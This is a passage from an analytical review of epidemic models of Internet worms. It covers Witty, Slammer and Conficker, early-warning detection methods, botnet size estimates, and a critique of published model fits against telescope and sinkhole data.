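Modellers also tried the coupled equations on a second outbreak, Witty. In *Emulating sequential scanning worms on the DETER testbed*, Li, Hamadeh and colleagues kept the structure of the general model but added the removal of infected machines, because Witty overwrote part of its host's disk after every 20,000 probes, which could crash the host. They assumed 3,000 networks with four vulnerable machines each. A network sent between 1,800 and 2,400 probes per second, depending on how many of its machines were infected.

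The simulated peak was only slightly higher than the recorded one, but Li and colleagues took the total of 12,000 from measurements of the outbreak, tried several removal rates and chose the one that fitted best. The simulated outbreak also grew too slowly at first because they started it with one infected machine, while the real worm had begun from a prepared list or from machines its author already controlled. They noted that starting with more machines would shift the curve earlier and make it match. The model used the same equations for Witty as for Slammer but changed most of the numbers, so it was fitted to the Witty outbreak rather than forecasting it.

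### Why removal made no difference to Slammer

Removing infected servers could affect Code Red because its outbreak lasted for hours, but Slammer spread too fast. Each infected server initially infected 6.7 others per minute, so defenders would have had to remove each one within nine seconds on average to prevent the outbreak. If they had taken an hour, each early infection would have led to about 400 others, and the worm would have infected practically every vulnerable server.

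Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many had configured their routers and firewalls to drop UDP packets addressed to port 1434, which SQL Server used. This filter was unusually easy to apply because little essential Internet traffic used that port. If the worm had attacked web servers, operators would have had to choose between blocking it and keeping websites available. But Slammer had infected nearly all its targets long before even the earliest filters were in place, so they cut the worm's traffic without reducing the number of infected machines.

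The SI model assumes that infection is permanent, which was almost exactly right for Slammer's first ten minutes. It also assumes a constant K, which no longer held after one or two minutes. Slammer's recorded scan rate declined over the following twelve hours, but filters caused much of it. An SIR model fitted to that decline would estimate how quickly probes were removed, and would count a server as removed even if it was still infected and sending packets that a router discarded.

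## Forecasting an outbreak while it runs: attempts from 2003 to 2008

Slammer infected most of its targets before anyone could have read an analysis of it, so a useful forecast of such a worm has to come from a computer within seconds or minutes. Zou and colleagues proposed a system for this in October 2003. It would collect counts from monitors across the Internet, estimate a new worm's growth rate while few of its targets were infected, and raise an alarm.

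### The early-warning method

Some monitors would record probes arriving at unused addresses, as a network telescope does. Others would sit at the exits of local networks and record outgoing probes, which show how fast an infected machine inside is probing and how it picks addresses. For Code Red, a monitor at an exit could have shown whether 11 probes per second went to 11 different addresses or included repeated packets to fewer.

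Zou and colleagues wrote the SI model in steps of one monitoring interval, such as a minute. With I(t) machines infected after interval t, and K as the rate per interval,

I(t) = (1 + K)I(t − 1) − (K/N)I(t − 1)².

If each infected machine sends s probes per interval and the monitors cover a share p of all addresses, they receive psI probes on average. The counts Z therefore follow an equation of the same form,

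Z(t) = (1 + K)Z(t − 1) − cZ(t − 1)² + noise,

where c = K/(Nps). This means that K can be estimated from the raw counts without knowing p or s. The procedure is as follows:

1. The system watches the number of stray probes to each port. In the simulations, estimation began once the count had been above twice its normal level for three intervals in a row.
2. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating unknown quantities from noisy measurements as they arrive, predicts each count from the previous one, using its current estimates of K and c.
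3. The filter compares the prediction with the actual count and adjusts both estimates to reduce the error. The adjustments get smaller as data accumulate.
4. If the estimate of K settles around a positive value, the system reports a worm. If it settles around zero, or never settles, the system treats the surge as noise.

Zou and colleagues based the alarm on the trend in traffic rather than its volume, because a burst of stray traffic can be large without growing exponentially.

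The filter estimates c poorly while few machines are infected, so Zou and colleagues calculated N as K × 2^32/s and took s from the monitors at network exits. Any percentage error in K then carries over to N. If K is 20% too high when 2% of Code Red's targets are infected, the forecast puts the midpoint of the outbreak about 16 minutes too early.

The filter can also use the number of infected addresses seen so far, C(t), which gave smoother estimates of K. This count lags behind the true number, so Zou and colleagues derived a correction. If q = (1 − p)^s is the chance that an infected machine escapes notice for one interval, the estimated number of infected machines is

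[C(t + 1) − qC(t)] / (1 − q).

The correction also magnifies random errors in the counts. According to the paper's variance formula, it multiplies these errors by about 16 with 2^20 (roughly a million) monitored addresses, by 130 with 2^17 and by 1,000 with 2^14.

### How early was the alarm?

Zou and colleagues tested the method on simulated versions of Code Red and Slammer, with 2^20 monitored addresses. The estimate of K had settled by the time each worm had infected 1% to 2% of its targets, although it was still very rough for Code Red. The last column below gives the time remaining until the midpoint, calculated from the SI model.

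| Simulated worm | 1% infected after | 2% infected after | Time from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 10 machines at the start | 199 min | 223 min | 2 h 33 min |
| Code Red, 1,000 machines at the start | 45 min | 69 min | 2 h 33 min |
| Slammer | 45 s | – | 49 s |

Network operators could have installed filters against Code Red in two and a half hours. Zou and colleagues recognised that only an automatic defence could have reacted in 49 seconds. With such a defence, a false alarm would have blocked legitimate traffic without a human check.

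These results are evidence about the statistics more than about worms, because the simulated worms followed the same SI model whose parameters the filter was estimating. Zou and colleagues took the background noise for Code Red from Goldsmith's counts at a single network and scaled it up, then reused it for Slammer because they had no such data for that worm. They gave no false-alarm rate and no numerical rule for when an estimate had settled. Their simulation of Slammer also left out congestion. The real worm began to fill network links after about a minute, and from then on a monitor's reports might not have got through.

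The method also depends on where the monitors are if a worm doesn't choose its targets uniformly. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2005) found in *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms* that the monitored addresses must be spread as widely as possible to track a worm that tries addresses in sequence, as Blaster did in 2003.

Rohloff and Başar reached a much more pessimistic result in *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*. Even a detector that knew the worm's parameters exactly and used an optimal statistical test could not achieve a false-alarm rate much below 10% if it had to detect Code Red before 10% of the targets were infected. Slammer was easier to detect because it changed the traffic faster, but a very low false-alarm rate was possible only once at least 14% of its targets were infected.

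The two results are compatible because the monitors differ so much in size. Rohloff and Başar's examples use 15 addresses. With 1% of Code Red's targets infected, those addresses receive one worm probe every eight hours and about 75 stray packets an hour. At the same stage in Zou and colleagues' simulation, the monitors receive about 315 worm probes and 30 stray ones a minute. Zou and colleagues also assumed far less noise per address, since they counted only probes to web servers. An early warning of Code Red was therefore plausible for a large shared system, but not for a small organisation watching only its own spare addresses.

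### Chance in the first minutes

Nicol (2006), in *The Impact of Stochastic Variance on Worm Propagation and Detection*, traced most of the chance variation between outbreaks of the same worm to the waiting times between early infections. In experiments with a detailed model of Code Red, measures commonly used to detect worms had "very very high" variance.

Rohloff and Başar's formulas show where this comes from. While i machines are infected and i is small, the wait for the next infection averages 1/(Ki), and its standard deviation is just as large. The waits are independent, so their variances add up. For an outbreak that starts with m machines, the standard deviation of the time to reach half the population is approximately

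(1/K) × √(1/m² + 1/(m + 1)² + 1/(m + 2)² + …).

Starting from one machine, the first wait alone contributes 61% of the variance, and the first ten contribute 94%. For the two measured outbreaks the formula gives these standard deviations:

| Machines infected at the start | Code Red, July (K = 1.8 per hour) | Slammer (K = 6.7 per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 min | 11 s |
| 10 | 11 min | 3 s |
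| 100 | 3 min | 1 s |

Rohloff and Başar modeled a slower Code Red, with K at about 0.8 per hour, and found that identical worms could reach half the population hours apart. In their graphs, the number infected at a given time across 100 runs from one machine had a standard deviation of up to roughly 70,000, a fifth of the population. When half the population was infected at the start, the standard deviation never rose much above 200 machines. The curves for outbreaks that started from one machine had practically the same shape and were only shifted in time.

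The formula also agrees with Zou and colleagues' 2003 simulations of Code Red, which started with ten infected machines. The time to infect 2% of the targets should differ by about five standard deviations, or 54 minutes, between the fastest and slowest of 100 runs. In the simulations, the gap was 58 minutes.

The two-factor simulations of Zou and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their runs differed by at most 0.227% of the population. The runs agreed so closely because attacks came at fixed intervals and nearly every early one hit a vulnerable machine on schedule. The simulations left out the search for targets, which is the main source of chance. Starting from ten machines instead of one cannot explain the agreement, because with random waits a typical shift in timing would still have moved the steep part of the curve by several percent of the population.

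Most of this uncertainty is gone by the time a forecaster can raise an alarm. With 3,600 machines infected, 1% of Code Red's targets, chance changes the remaining time to the midpoint by only about half a minute. Errors in K and N matter much more from then on.

### The Witty worm

Witty began to spread on the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time, one day after Internet Security Systems (ISS) and eEye announced a flaw in ISS's firewall and monitoring products. Like Slammer, it sent copies to random addresses as fast as its host's connection allowed. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that it infected at most 12,000 machines. They saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and 160 after thirty. From the second minute on, growth followed the usual S-curve, and the number of active machines levelled off after about 45 minutes.

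Mikko of the security company F-Secure thought 12,000 was too low (Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*), partly because many machines had corrupted themselves before they became visible. Machines that could reach the Internet freely are unlikely to have gone unseen, because Witty sent 20,000 packets before it first tried to overwrite part of a disk, and about 78 of those would have gone to the San Diego telescope. Mikko also argued that firewalls hid infections inside companies, which is harder to dismiss.

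The SI model predicts Witty's speed reasonably well if the forecaster knows the starting conditions. Infected machines averaged 970 packets per second at the peak, which gives a K of 0.16 per minute. Starting from the 160 machines infected at thirty seconds, the model reaches a third of the population 23 minutes after release. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) reports that the worm took about 17 minutes. A forecast starting from a single machine would have predicted 54 minutes. The packet rate matters just as much. With the average for the whole outbreak, 357 per second, the model needs an hour even from 160 machines.

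A flaw in how Witty chose addresses allows a better test of the model, because the test needs no estimate of K. The worm built each address from halves of two successive random numbers. Kumar and colleagues found that, as a result, it never probed about 10% of all addresses and probed another 10% twice as often as the rest. If the probes were otherwise random, the share of double-rate targets still uninfected should be the square of the share for ordinary targets. After 1,000 seconds, Witty had infected about a third of the ordinary targets it would eventually infect, so it should have infected 56% of the double-rate group. They observed about half.

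The same groups also provide an estimate of how close Witty came to saturation. After 75 minutes the telescope had seen 10,638 ordinary addresses and 1,409 double-rate ones. The double-rate group should be overrepresented by a factor of two early in an outbreak, and this excess should disappear by saturation. The actual factor was 1.05, which implies that Witty had infected about 95% of the vulnerable machines it could reach. Changing addresses make this figure less precise, but unlike the saturation estimates for Code Red, it does not depend on the infection curve having flattened.

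Researchers disagree about why Witty infected so many machines in its first seconds. Shannon and Moore calculated that one copy probing at random almost certainly would not have found 110 victims in ten seconds. They concluded that the attacker had used a list of vulnerable machines or had already taken over a group of them. Kumar and colleagues favoured a list. They found that twelve of the machines infected in the first ten seconds had addresses that Witty's random probing never tried, and concluded that the worm had targeted a US military base. They also identified the machine that released the worm, which was running different code from all the others.

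Errata Security (2014) argued that there was no list. Some of the vulnerable products monitored whole networks, and a packet addressed to any machine on those networks could infect them. A sensor watching a /8 would receive one random probe in 256, so a single copy of Witty could infect it in a fraction of a second. Errata Security's evidence came from the worm's packets, which Witty padded with leftover data from its host's memory. Later copies inherited at least 121 bytes of this padding, so a hundred machines on a list should have left about a hundred different patterns. Errata Security found two, both from addresses assigned to Fort Huachuca, an Army base responsible for monitoring sensors across the Army's networks.

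The padding is more direct evidence than the speed of the first infections, and it casts doubt on the list. Shannon and Moore's calculation assumed, as the SI model does, that each vulnerable machine could be hit at only one address, which was false for the sensors. Under either explanation, a forecast based on one starting machine and 12,000 equal targets would have been wrong about the first minute.

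An early-warning system would have had trouble with Witty for other reasons too. The worm had infected 1% of its targets within thirty seconds and, by the SI model, 2% after about three minutes. A system that waited for three high one-minute counts would only just have begun its estimate by then. The telescope's connection filled up about 800 seconds after the release, when less than a third of the eventual victims were infected. From that point its count stayed near 11,000 packets per second, so the outbreak appeared to have levelled off while it was still growing. Kumar and colleagues estimated that the telescope was losing nearly 30% of the traffic from even the best-connected machines.

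Later modelling, including the coupled equations fitted to Witty, provides little evidence of how well a forecast would have done. In *Deriving a Closed-Form Expression for Worm-Scanning Strategies*, Chen, Chen and Li took parameters from Witty but checked their formula against simulations and another model.

Witty's destruction of its hosts shortened the outbreak but had almost no effect on how far the worm spread, because it had already reached its targets. Half of the infected machines were inactive after twelve hours, and Shannon and Moore believed this was mainly because the worm had crashed them. That is a removal rate of about 6% an hour, while each early copy was infecting nearly ten machines an hour.

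### Warnings of worse worms

In 2002 Staniford and colleagues warned that attackers could take over vast numbers of machines and use them to flood other sites or to steal and corrupt data. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the Internet had been lucky that earlier worms were not very malicious, and could not rely on that luck. By 2004 researchers were describing flash worms, which would carry a precomputed list of targets for each copy to attack. If every copy infected ten others, such a worm would reach a million machines in six generations and waste very few probes.

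Witty confirmed part of these warnings within months. Shannon and Moore called it the first widespread Internet worm with a destructive payload, and no earlier worm had appeared so soon after a flaw was announced. But the worst forecasts had not come true by the end of 2008. No flash worm had appeared, and no scanning worm had spread faster than Slammer. In *Worm Early Warning System Late to the Game*, Seltzer (2005) still considered network worms in some ways the scariest Internet attacks.

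Shannon and Moore made a different forecast that held up better. They considered botnets a more sinister threat than worms, because botnet operators could hide the infected machines and change what they did, and they expected worms to become stealthier and more flexible. The botnet of 350,000 machines that Dagon and colleagues studied in 2006 had spread by random scanning, so attackers had kept the technique and added remote control. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason not to build the fastest possible worm, since an outbreak that fills the Internet's links alerts every network operator at once.

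The equations could not have predicted any of this. They start with a worm already released, and K, N and the removal rate don't measure whether anyone wants to release one. On 18 March 2004 a modeller could have worked out that a fast worm would overrun the flawed firewalls in about an hour, but could have done a similar calculation for many other flaws that nobody ever used for a worm. Witty appeared because one attacker, who either had the skill to write it in a day or had prepared it beforehand, decided to release it.

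## Conficker's outbreak in November 2008: a good first-day fit that implied extinction

Conficker combined random scanning with remote control, much as Shannon and Moore had expected worms after Witty to do. It attacked a flaw in the Windows file and printer sharing service. Microsoft had released a patch on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the outbreak. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran point out in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that machines with automatic updates were safe, and that infections were densest where pirated copies of Windows were common and regular patching was rare.

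An infected machine sent its target a request that made the target connect back and download the whole worm. Leder and Werner explain in *Know Your Enemy* (2009) that the worm then installed itself as a Windows service. It therefore survived a reboot, unlike Code Red.

Symantec's *The Downadup Codex*, a collection of analyses from November 2008 to June 2009, describes how Conficker chose its targets. The worm probed every address in its own local network, the last 100 machines it had infected, random addresses, and the /24 block around each new victim and the ten blocks before it. It paused for 0.1 to 2 seconds after each probe to avoid attention. A fault in its random number generator limited its random probes to about a quarter of all addresses.

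The first version depended on a file on the website of the company MaxMind, a weakness that no epidemic model could have included. The worm used the file to look up a target's country and guess the language of its copy of Windows, and the attack worked only if the guess was right. According to Symantec, once MaxMind removed the file, the worm could spread little beyond local networks it had already reached. A second version, Conficker B, appeared at the end of December with the file built in. It also copied itself to USB drives and tried about 240 common passwords on other machines in the same network. The formula for K omits these routes because they do not depend on random probing.

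Infected machines checked for instructions at domain names that changed daily. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the company Support Intelligence registered 500 of these names a day. In February 2009 Microsoft, domain registries, security companies and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, began a joint effort that became the Conficker Working Group. The worm's creators responded with Conficker C, an update for machines already infected, which generated 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains. Blocking the names disrupted the creators' control but did not clean any machines, so it had no direct effect on the removal rate.

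### A model with three kinds of probing

Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2015), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, modelled 21 November 2008, the first day of the outbreak, when only the original version was spreading. In their model, each infected machine can probe random addresses (global), its own /24 block (local) and ten nearby blocks (neighbourhood). The model advances in ten-minute steps, and a recovered machine cannot be infected again.

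Let N be the number of vulnerable addresses, M the number of blocks that contain at least one of them, and m the average number of such blocks among ten neighbours. In one step, an infected machine infects a particular vulnerable one with probability g by global probing, l by local probing if they share a block, and h by neighbourhood probing if their blocks are close. With I machines infected, a susceptible machine has on average I/M infected machines in its own block and mI/M in the nearby ones. It escapes infection during the step with probability

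P = (1 − g)^I × (1 − l)^(I/M) × (1 − h)^(mI/M),

so X = (1 − P)S of the S susceptible machines become infected. If a share γ of the infected machines recovers in each step, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered machines change by

ΔS = −X

ΔI = X − γI

ΔR = γI.

The data came from CAIDA's /8 telescope. Zhang and colleagues selected packets sent to port 445, which the worm attacked, and discarded any source the telescope had recorded on 12 or 19 November. This left 430,135 addresses in 92,267 blocks, an average of 4.7 per block, with m equal to 4.3. They treated an address as infected from its first packet and as recovered after its last packet of the day.

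They used the location of each new infection to infer which kind of probing had caused it. An infection counted as local if its address block already contained an infected address, as neighbourhood if only a nearby block did, and as global otherwise. By this rule, 61% of infections were local, 23% neighbourhood and 16% global.

They obtained g, l and h from these counts. To work out how the worm divided its probes among the three ranges, they assumed that every probe that reaches a vulnerable machine infects it. If an infected machine sends λ probes per step and aims a share α of them at a range of A addresses, it infects a particular vulnerable machine in that range with probability αλ/A. Applying this formula to each range gives λ = 82.5 probes per step and the shares in the table. The last column is calculated from the published values.

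| Kind of probing | Share of probes | Addresses in range | Chance of infecting one particular machine in ten minutes, if all probes were of this kind | New infections per infected machine in ten minutes, early in the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 89.1% | 2^30 | 0.000000077 | 0.029 |
| Local | 5.3% | 256 | 0.32 | 0.080 |
| Neighbourhood | 5.6% | 2,560 | 0.032 | 0.036 |

The recovery rate γ was 0.064 per step, so an infection lasted 156 minutes on average. Zhang and colleagues started the equations from the numbers recorded at 04:00, when 3,945 addresses were infected and 2,291 had recovered. The resulting curve closely matched the recorded outbreak.

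### What the close match tested

Zhang and colleagues called this curve a prediction, but they had averaged its parameters over the hours from 04:00 to 16:00 on the same day, and they set N to the number of addresses the telescope had seen by the end of the day. They measured how fast machines moved from one group to the next and added up those changes, whereas Staniford had fitted his Code Red curve directly to the data. A curve calculated from average rates will usually resemble the data those rates came from, so the match mainly shows that the calculation is consistent.

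The match also provides no evidence for three separate kinds of probing. All three exponents in the formula for P are multiples of I, so P equals c^I, where c is a constant. An ordinary SIR model with one infection rate and no local probing therefore produces exactly the same curve. It runs in ten-minute steps, with a K of 0.145 per step, or 0.87 per hour, and a reproduction number of 2.3. The three kinds of probing reduce to one rate because the equations use the average number of infected machines per block, although real infections were concentrated in some blocks and absent from others.

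The evidence for the three kinds therefore comes from the attribution rule, which probably overstates local infection. The rule counts a random probe as local if it hits a block that already has an infected machine, and such blocks became more common as the day went on. If a provider moves an infected machine to another address in the same block, the rule also records a recovery and a new local infection, although nothing has spread.

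CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* offers a different test, based on the worm's faulty random number generator, which prevented its random probes from reaching some addresses. Before the outbreak, about 25% of the addresses probing port 445 were ones those probes could reach. Among new sources between 01:30 and 05:00 UTC on 21 November, the share rose above 70%, which suggests that random probing was the main route of infection at first. In the fitted model, global probing causes only about 20% of infections from the start. Local spread may well have become the main route later in the day, but a model with constant rates cannot show this change.

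The rate of 82.5 probes per step, or about eight a minute, was also inferred, not counted from packets. In an extract CAIDA published from that morning, one infected machine probed 12 telescope addresses in 67 seconds. Multiplying by 256 gives about 45 addresses a second, over 300 times the inferred average. That machine may not have been typical, and Porras and colleagues watched another that probed very little. But the inferred rate counts only successful probes, and many attacks must have failed because the worm guessed the wrong language or a home router blocked the download. The rate is therefore weak support for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the worm probed slowly to avoid detection.

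### Silence counted as recovery

The rule for recovery has more serious consequences. Zhang and colleagues counted a machine as recovered from the time of its last packet on 21 November, even if it was only switched off overnight or was still probing at midnight, when the data ended. They listed being switched off as one form of recovery and considered the effect of daily switching marginal, which it may be over a few hours. But in their equations a recovered machine never becomes infectious again, whereas Conficker restarted whenever Windows did.

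Other errors make the infections look shorter than they were. At the inferred rate, an infected machine would reach the telescope only once every 35 minutes on average, so its infection would seem to start late and end early. Correcting for this would lengthen the average infection from 156 minutes to about three hours. Some of the 2,291 addresses that had "recovered" by 04:00 may never have had Conficker, since CAIDA dated the worm's first probe to 01:44. Before the outbreak, the telescope already recorded 1,000 to 2,000 sources an hour on port 445, and CAIDA had no good way to filter them out.

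Suppose the worm had infected 400,000 machines and had no targets left. With a 156-minute recovery time, the number infected would fall by 6.4% every ten minutes and drop below one after about 33 hours. Continuing the full model from its published starting values gives a similar result, although Zhang and colleagues did not publish this continuation.

| Time | Susceptible | Infected | Recovered |
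|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November, 04:00 | 423,899 | 3,945 | 2,291 |
| 21 November, 12:00 | 271,000 | 72,000 | 87,000 |
| 21 November, 16:00 | 140,000 | 78,000 | 213,000 |
| End of 21 November | 70,000 | 16,000 | 344,000 |
| End of 22 November | 61,000 | 30 | 369,000 |

On this curve, the worm dies out around midday on 23 November and never infects about 61,000 of the 430,135 machines in the data. But each machine was in the data because the telescope had recorded it as infected on the first day.

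CAIDA's counts from the same telescope began to diverge from the curve within hours. They reached their first-day peak between 17:00 and 18:00 UTC, when 114,911 addresses probed port 445. In the model, about 84,000 machines were infected at some point in that hour, and the number was already falling. CAIDA's counts then followed a steady daily cycle into December, and on 1 December the hourly count reached 145,586, above the first-day peak. USB drives and guessed passwords cannot explain this, because Conficker B, the first version to spread through them, had not yet appeared.

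The daily rhythm requires machines to come back, either because they stayed infected or because the worm infected them again, and both happened. Leder and Werner report that several organisations saw cleaned machines become infected again after a reboot, and Symantec thought the worm returned to its earlier victims partly to reinfect them. An SIR model excludes both possibilities, while the time-zone model of Dagon and colleagues allows for machines that stay infected.

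### Would random probing alone have failed?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that Conficker would have vanished if it had used only one kind of probing. They argued that the infection rate from global probing was many orders of magnitude below the recovery rate. But the infection rate they used, 0.000000077, is the chance of infecting one particular machine, and there were 430,135 to infect. They made the same mistake in claiming that one new infection takes more than 10 million global probes. With 430,135 vulnerable machines among 2^30 addresses, it takes about 2,500.

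*Optimizing Hybrid Spreading in Metapopulations* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) gives the correct comparison, which first multiplies the infection rate by the population. For Conficker, the resulting reproduction number is 0.52 if all probes are global, or 0.46 if global probing keeps its 89.1% share and the other two kinds are removed. In the fitted model, random probing alone therefore fell short of the threshold of one by a factor of about two.

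A factor of two is not much when the recovery time is so uncertain. In the next table, also calculated from the published values, the global infection rate is fixed and only the length of time a machine goes on probing changes.

| How long an infected machine probes | Reproduction number from global probing alone |
|---|---|
| 156 minutes | 0.46 |
| 5 hours 40 minutes | 1 |
| 24 hours | 4.2 |
| 8 hours a day for a week | 10 |
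| A whole week without a break | 30 |

Many owners took far longer than a week to clean their machines, so random probing alone would have caused a large outbreak, though a slower one. The claim that it could not rests almost entirely on counting machines as recovered once they went silent.

The claim is wrong for neighbourhood probing, even with the 156-minute recovery time. In Zhang and colleagues' own simulation of 100,000 blocks with five vulnerable machines each, neighbourhood probing alone caused a large but very slow outbreak. Only local probing was certain to fail, because it cannot spread beyond the block where it starts.

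Their more modest finding, that a mixture spreads faster, is easier to accept. Global probes find new blocks, and local probes then infect the machines inside them. In the simulations, the most contagious mixture was 40% global, 20% local and 40% neighbourhood probing. The exact proportions probably also depend on the recovery time, since they found in their theoretical paper that more global probing works better when infections last longer.

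In *Conficker and Beyond*, Shin and Gu (2010) also concluded that the worm spread mainly to nearby machines. They grouped /24 blocks that lay within the same /16 and within 100 kilometres of each other, and compared the number of infected addresses in each block. In 73% of the groups, the counts varied less than random infection would produce. They also identified infected blocks with 92% accuracy from the status of the nearest known blocks, using a fifth of the data as examples.

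Both results show that infections were clustered, but not how the worm reached the infected machines. Customers of one provider in one city may have the same unpatched version of Windows, and random probes would then find similar numbers of victims in every block. Infected machines whose addresses changed would have a similar effect, because each would be counted in several blocks. Shin and Gu also used data from January 2010, long after Conficker B had added other ways to spread.

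### How many machines were infected?

Estimates of Conficker's size in early 2009 differed by several million, and none of them forecast its later size. On 6 January, Symantec correctly forecast that the worm would keep infecting computers in the near future, but it gave no number or date that could have clearly proved the forecast wrong.

News reports and security companies estimated that 9 to 15 million machines were infected in January. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, gives 3 million as a conservative minimum. Porras and colleagues thought the press figures were probably too high. By late January they had seen 4.7 million addresses with Conficker A and 6.7 million with Conficker B, but they estimated that fewer than 1 million machines with A and fewer than 3 million with B were active in early February. The number of addresses seen per day with Conficker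 A had settled at about 500,000, while the running total still rose by 100,000 a day. They suspected much of this rise came from machines changing address.

One estimate of the total came from the security company F-Secure, which added up the number of successful attacks each infected machine reported. The worm kept this number in a counter, which also rose when the worm attacked the same machine again or when antivirus software removed the new copy. Symantec found about 1,100 machines that each reported more than 10,000 successes, which would mean they had caused at least 11 million infections.

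The Register's *Conficker botnet wake up call only pinged zombie minority* (2009) suggested in April that the effective botnet might be much smaller than people had thought. The security company Kaspersky had counted 200,652 addresses in 24 hours on the network that infected machines used to exchange updates. Only machines with the latest version of the worm used that network, so the count is weak evidence of the total number of infected machines.

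| Estimate or count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses with Conficker A (Symantec) | One week, around New Year 2009 | Over 3 million |
| Active addresses, A and B (Porras and colleagues) | Early February 2009 | Under 1 million and under 3 million |
| Addresses on the update network (The Register) | 24 hours, April 2009 | 200,652 |
| Addresses contacting sinkholes (Shin and Gu) | Eight days, January 2010 | 24.9 million |

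Shin and Gu's total is the largest, but they counted every address seen in eight days and warned that the number might not be exact, so the total does not show that Conficker had grown eightfold in a year. In one Vietnamese provider's /16 network, over 40,000 of the 65,536 addresses appeared infected. It is much more likely that a smaller number of infected machines moved among those addresses than that most of the provider's customers had the worm.

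CAIDA's data allow a rough check on the early figures. On 25 January 2009, sinkholes recorded 1.51 million infected addresses and the telescope recorded 1.27 million sources, with 580,722 addresses on both lists. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations. The telescope recorded 38% of the addresses on the sinkhole list, and if it also recorded 38% of all infected addresses, the total would be about 3.3 million, close to the estimate of Porras and colleagues and far below 9 million.

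Rhiannon Weaver (not the Weaver who worked on Slammer) explains in *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (2010) why this method is unreliable for botnets. It requires a fixed population in which every individual is equally likely to be caught, but an address shared by 100 infected machines is much easier to catch than one used by a single machine. Weaver also criticised the early estimates because they were often raw daily counts with no margin of error.

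Weaver proposed estimating the number of infected machines from their behaviour instead of counting addresses. Conficker C probed random addresses to find other infected machines, and laboratory tests had measured how often. If each active machine sent a steady 200 probes every five minutes, an observer monitoring 0.15% of all addresses would receive an average of 3.6 probes an hour from each one, and would miss about one machine in 37 in any given hour.

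In Weaver's model, a machine can be off, probing in a burst after it starts, or settling back to its normal rate, and the chance of moving between these states depends on the time of day. A machine that goes silent in the evening still counts as infected and can start probing again in the morning. Zhang and colleagues would have counted it as permanently recovered.

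## Why Conficker did not die out: the record from 2009 to 2026

The SIR model of Conficker's first day implied that the worm would disappear by 23 November 2008. Eleven months later, according to Senki, more than seven million systems were infected. In *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone*, DiMino (2009), who ran the botnet-tracking Shadowserver Foundation, put the botnet at 6.5 million machines that December. Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown* reported that the count had been steady at around 6 million since the summer. According to Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP addresses*, Shadowserver counted IP addresses, so the number of infected machines could have been several times smaller, but the worm had clearly survived.

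### Six years of sinkhole logs

Asghari and colleagues measured the clean-up that followed. Conficker suited such a study because little else changed after the first months, and the attackers eventually abandoned the botnet. Later changes in the number of infected machines therefore mainly reflected what owners and Internet providers did.

The researchers studied 62 countries, made up of most of the developed world and others with many infected machines. For each country, they divided the average hourly count of addresses by the number of broadband subscribers. To remove false drops caused by sinkhole failures, they discarded the 10% of weekly values furthest from the median of the surrounding two months.

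In almost every country, infections grew fast, levelled off and then declined slowly. The plateaus ended around the last weeks of 2010. At its peak, the worm infected between 0.01% and just over 1% of a country's broadband subscribers, with a median of 0.1%. In the median country, the number of infections then fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, halving every 77 weeks. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected.

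Infections peaked earlier in countries where Conficker grew faster, so Asghari and colleagues concluded that the worm stopped growing because it had run out of vulnerable machines. No outside event explains why the decline began when it did. The patches came long before, and police arrested people linked to Conficker only in mid-2011, after the decline had begun.

A few of the countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres that told providers about infected customers and helped those customers clean their machines. Infections did not decline measurably faster in those countries. A test comparing decay rates in countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, so a difference this large would not be unusual if the centres had no effect. With so few centres, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a dramatic one.

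People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed the Conficker data to providers. The providers may have ignored it because the worm no longer had a controller. Asghari and colleagues thought ignoring the data was a mistake, since machines with Conficker were also open to other attacks. Over six weeks, 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a botnet used for bank fraud, also appeared in the Conficker logs. The overlap was 6% when compared day by day.

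National conditions were a much better guide to the height of the peak. Software piracy and an index of computing and telecommunications development together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of Windows XP or Vista, on a logarithmic scale. Peaks were 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy, and 2.2 times as high in less developed countries as in more developed ones. Piracy is a plausible cause because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates. However, the 78% applies only to peak infections and does not explain why machines stayed infected.

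### Why Asghari and colleagues rejected epidemic models

Asghari and colleagues first tried several epidemic models, which assume constant rates of infection and removal. That assumption may be acceptable for a few weeks but not for six years. The SIR model fitted the data reasonably well, but it rules out reinfection, which several companies had experienced. For some countries, different combinations of SIR parameters fitted equally well, much as several mechanisms could each explain Code Red's evening decline. Comparing countries' clean-up rates would have been meaningless if each rate could take several values.

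They instead used a curve that describes the numbers without explaining them. Up to a time t₁, the number of infected machines follows a logistic curve, and afterwards it decays exponentially:

n(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) before t₁

n(t) = H e^(−g(t − t₁)) from t₁ onwards.

L is the ceiling of the logistic curve, r its growth rate and t₀ its midpoint. H is the curve's height at t₁, and g is the decay rate, with a median of 0.009 a week. The curve fitted the data from all 62 countries closely, with R² (the share of variation it accounts for) between 0.95 and 1. It fitted better than the SIR model in almost every country, even after a correction for its one extra parameter.

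Unlike the removal rate γ in the epidemic models, the decay rate g is net of new infections. If owners clean ten machines while the worm infects nine others, g reflects a loss of only one machine.

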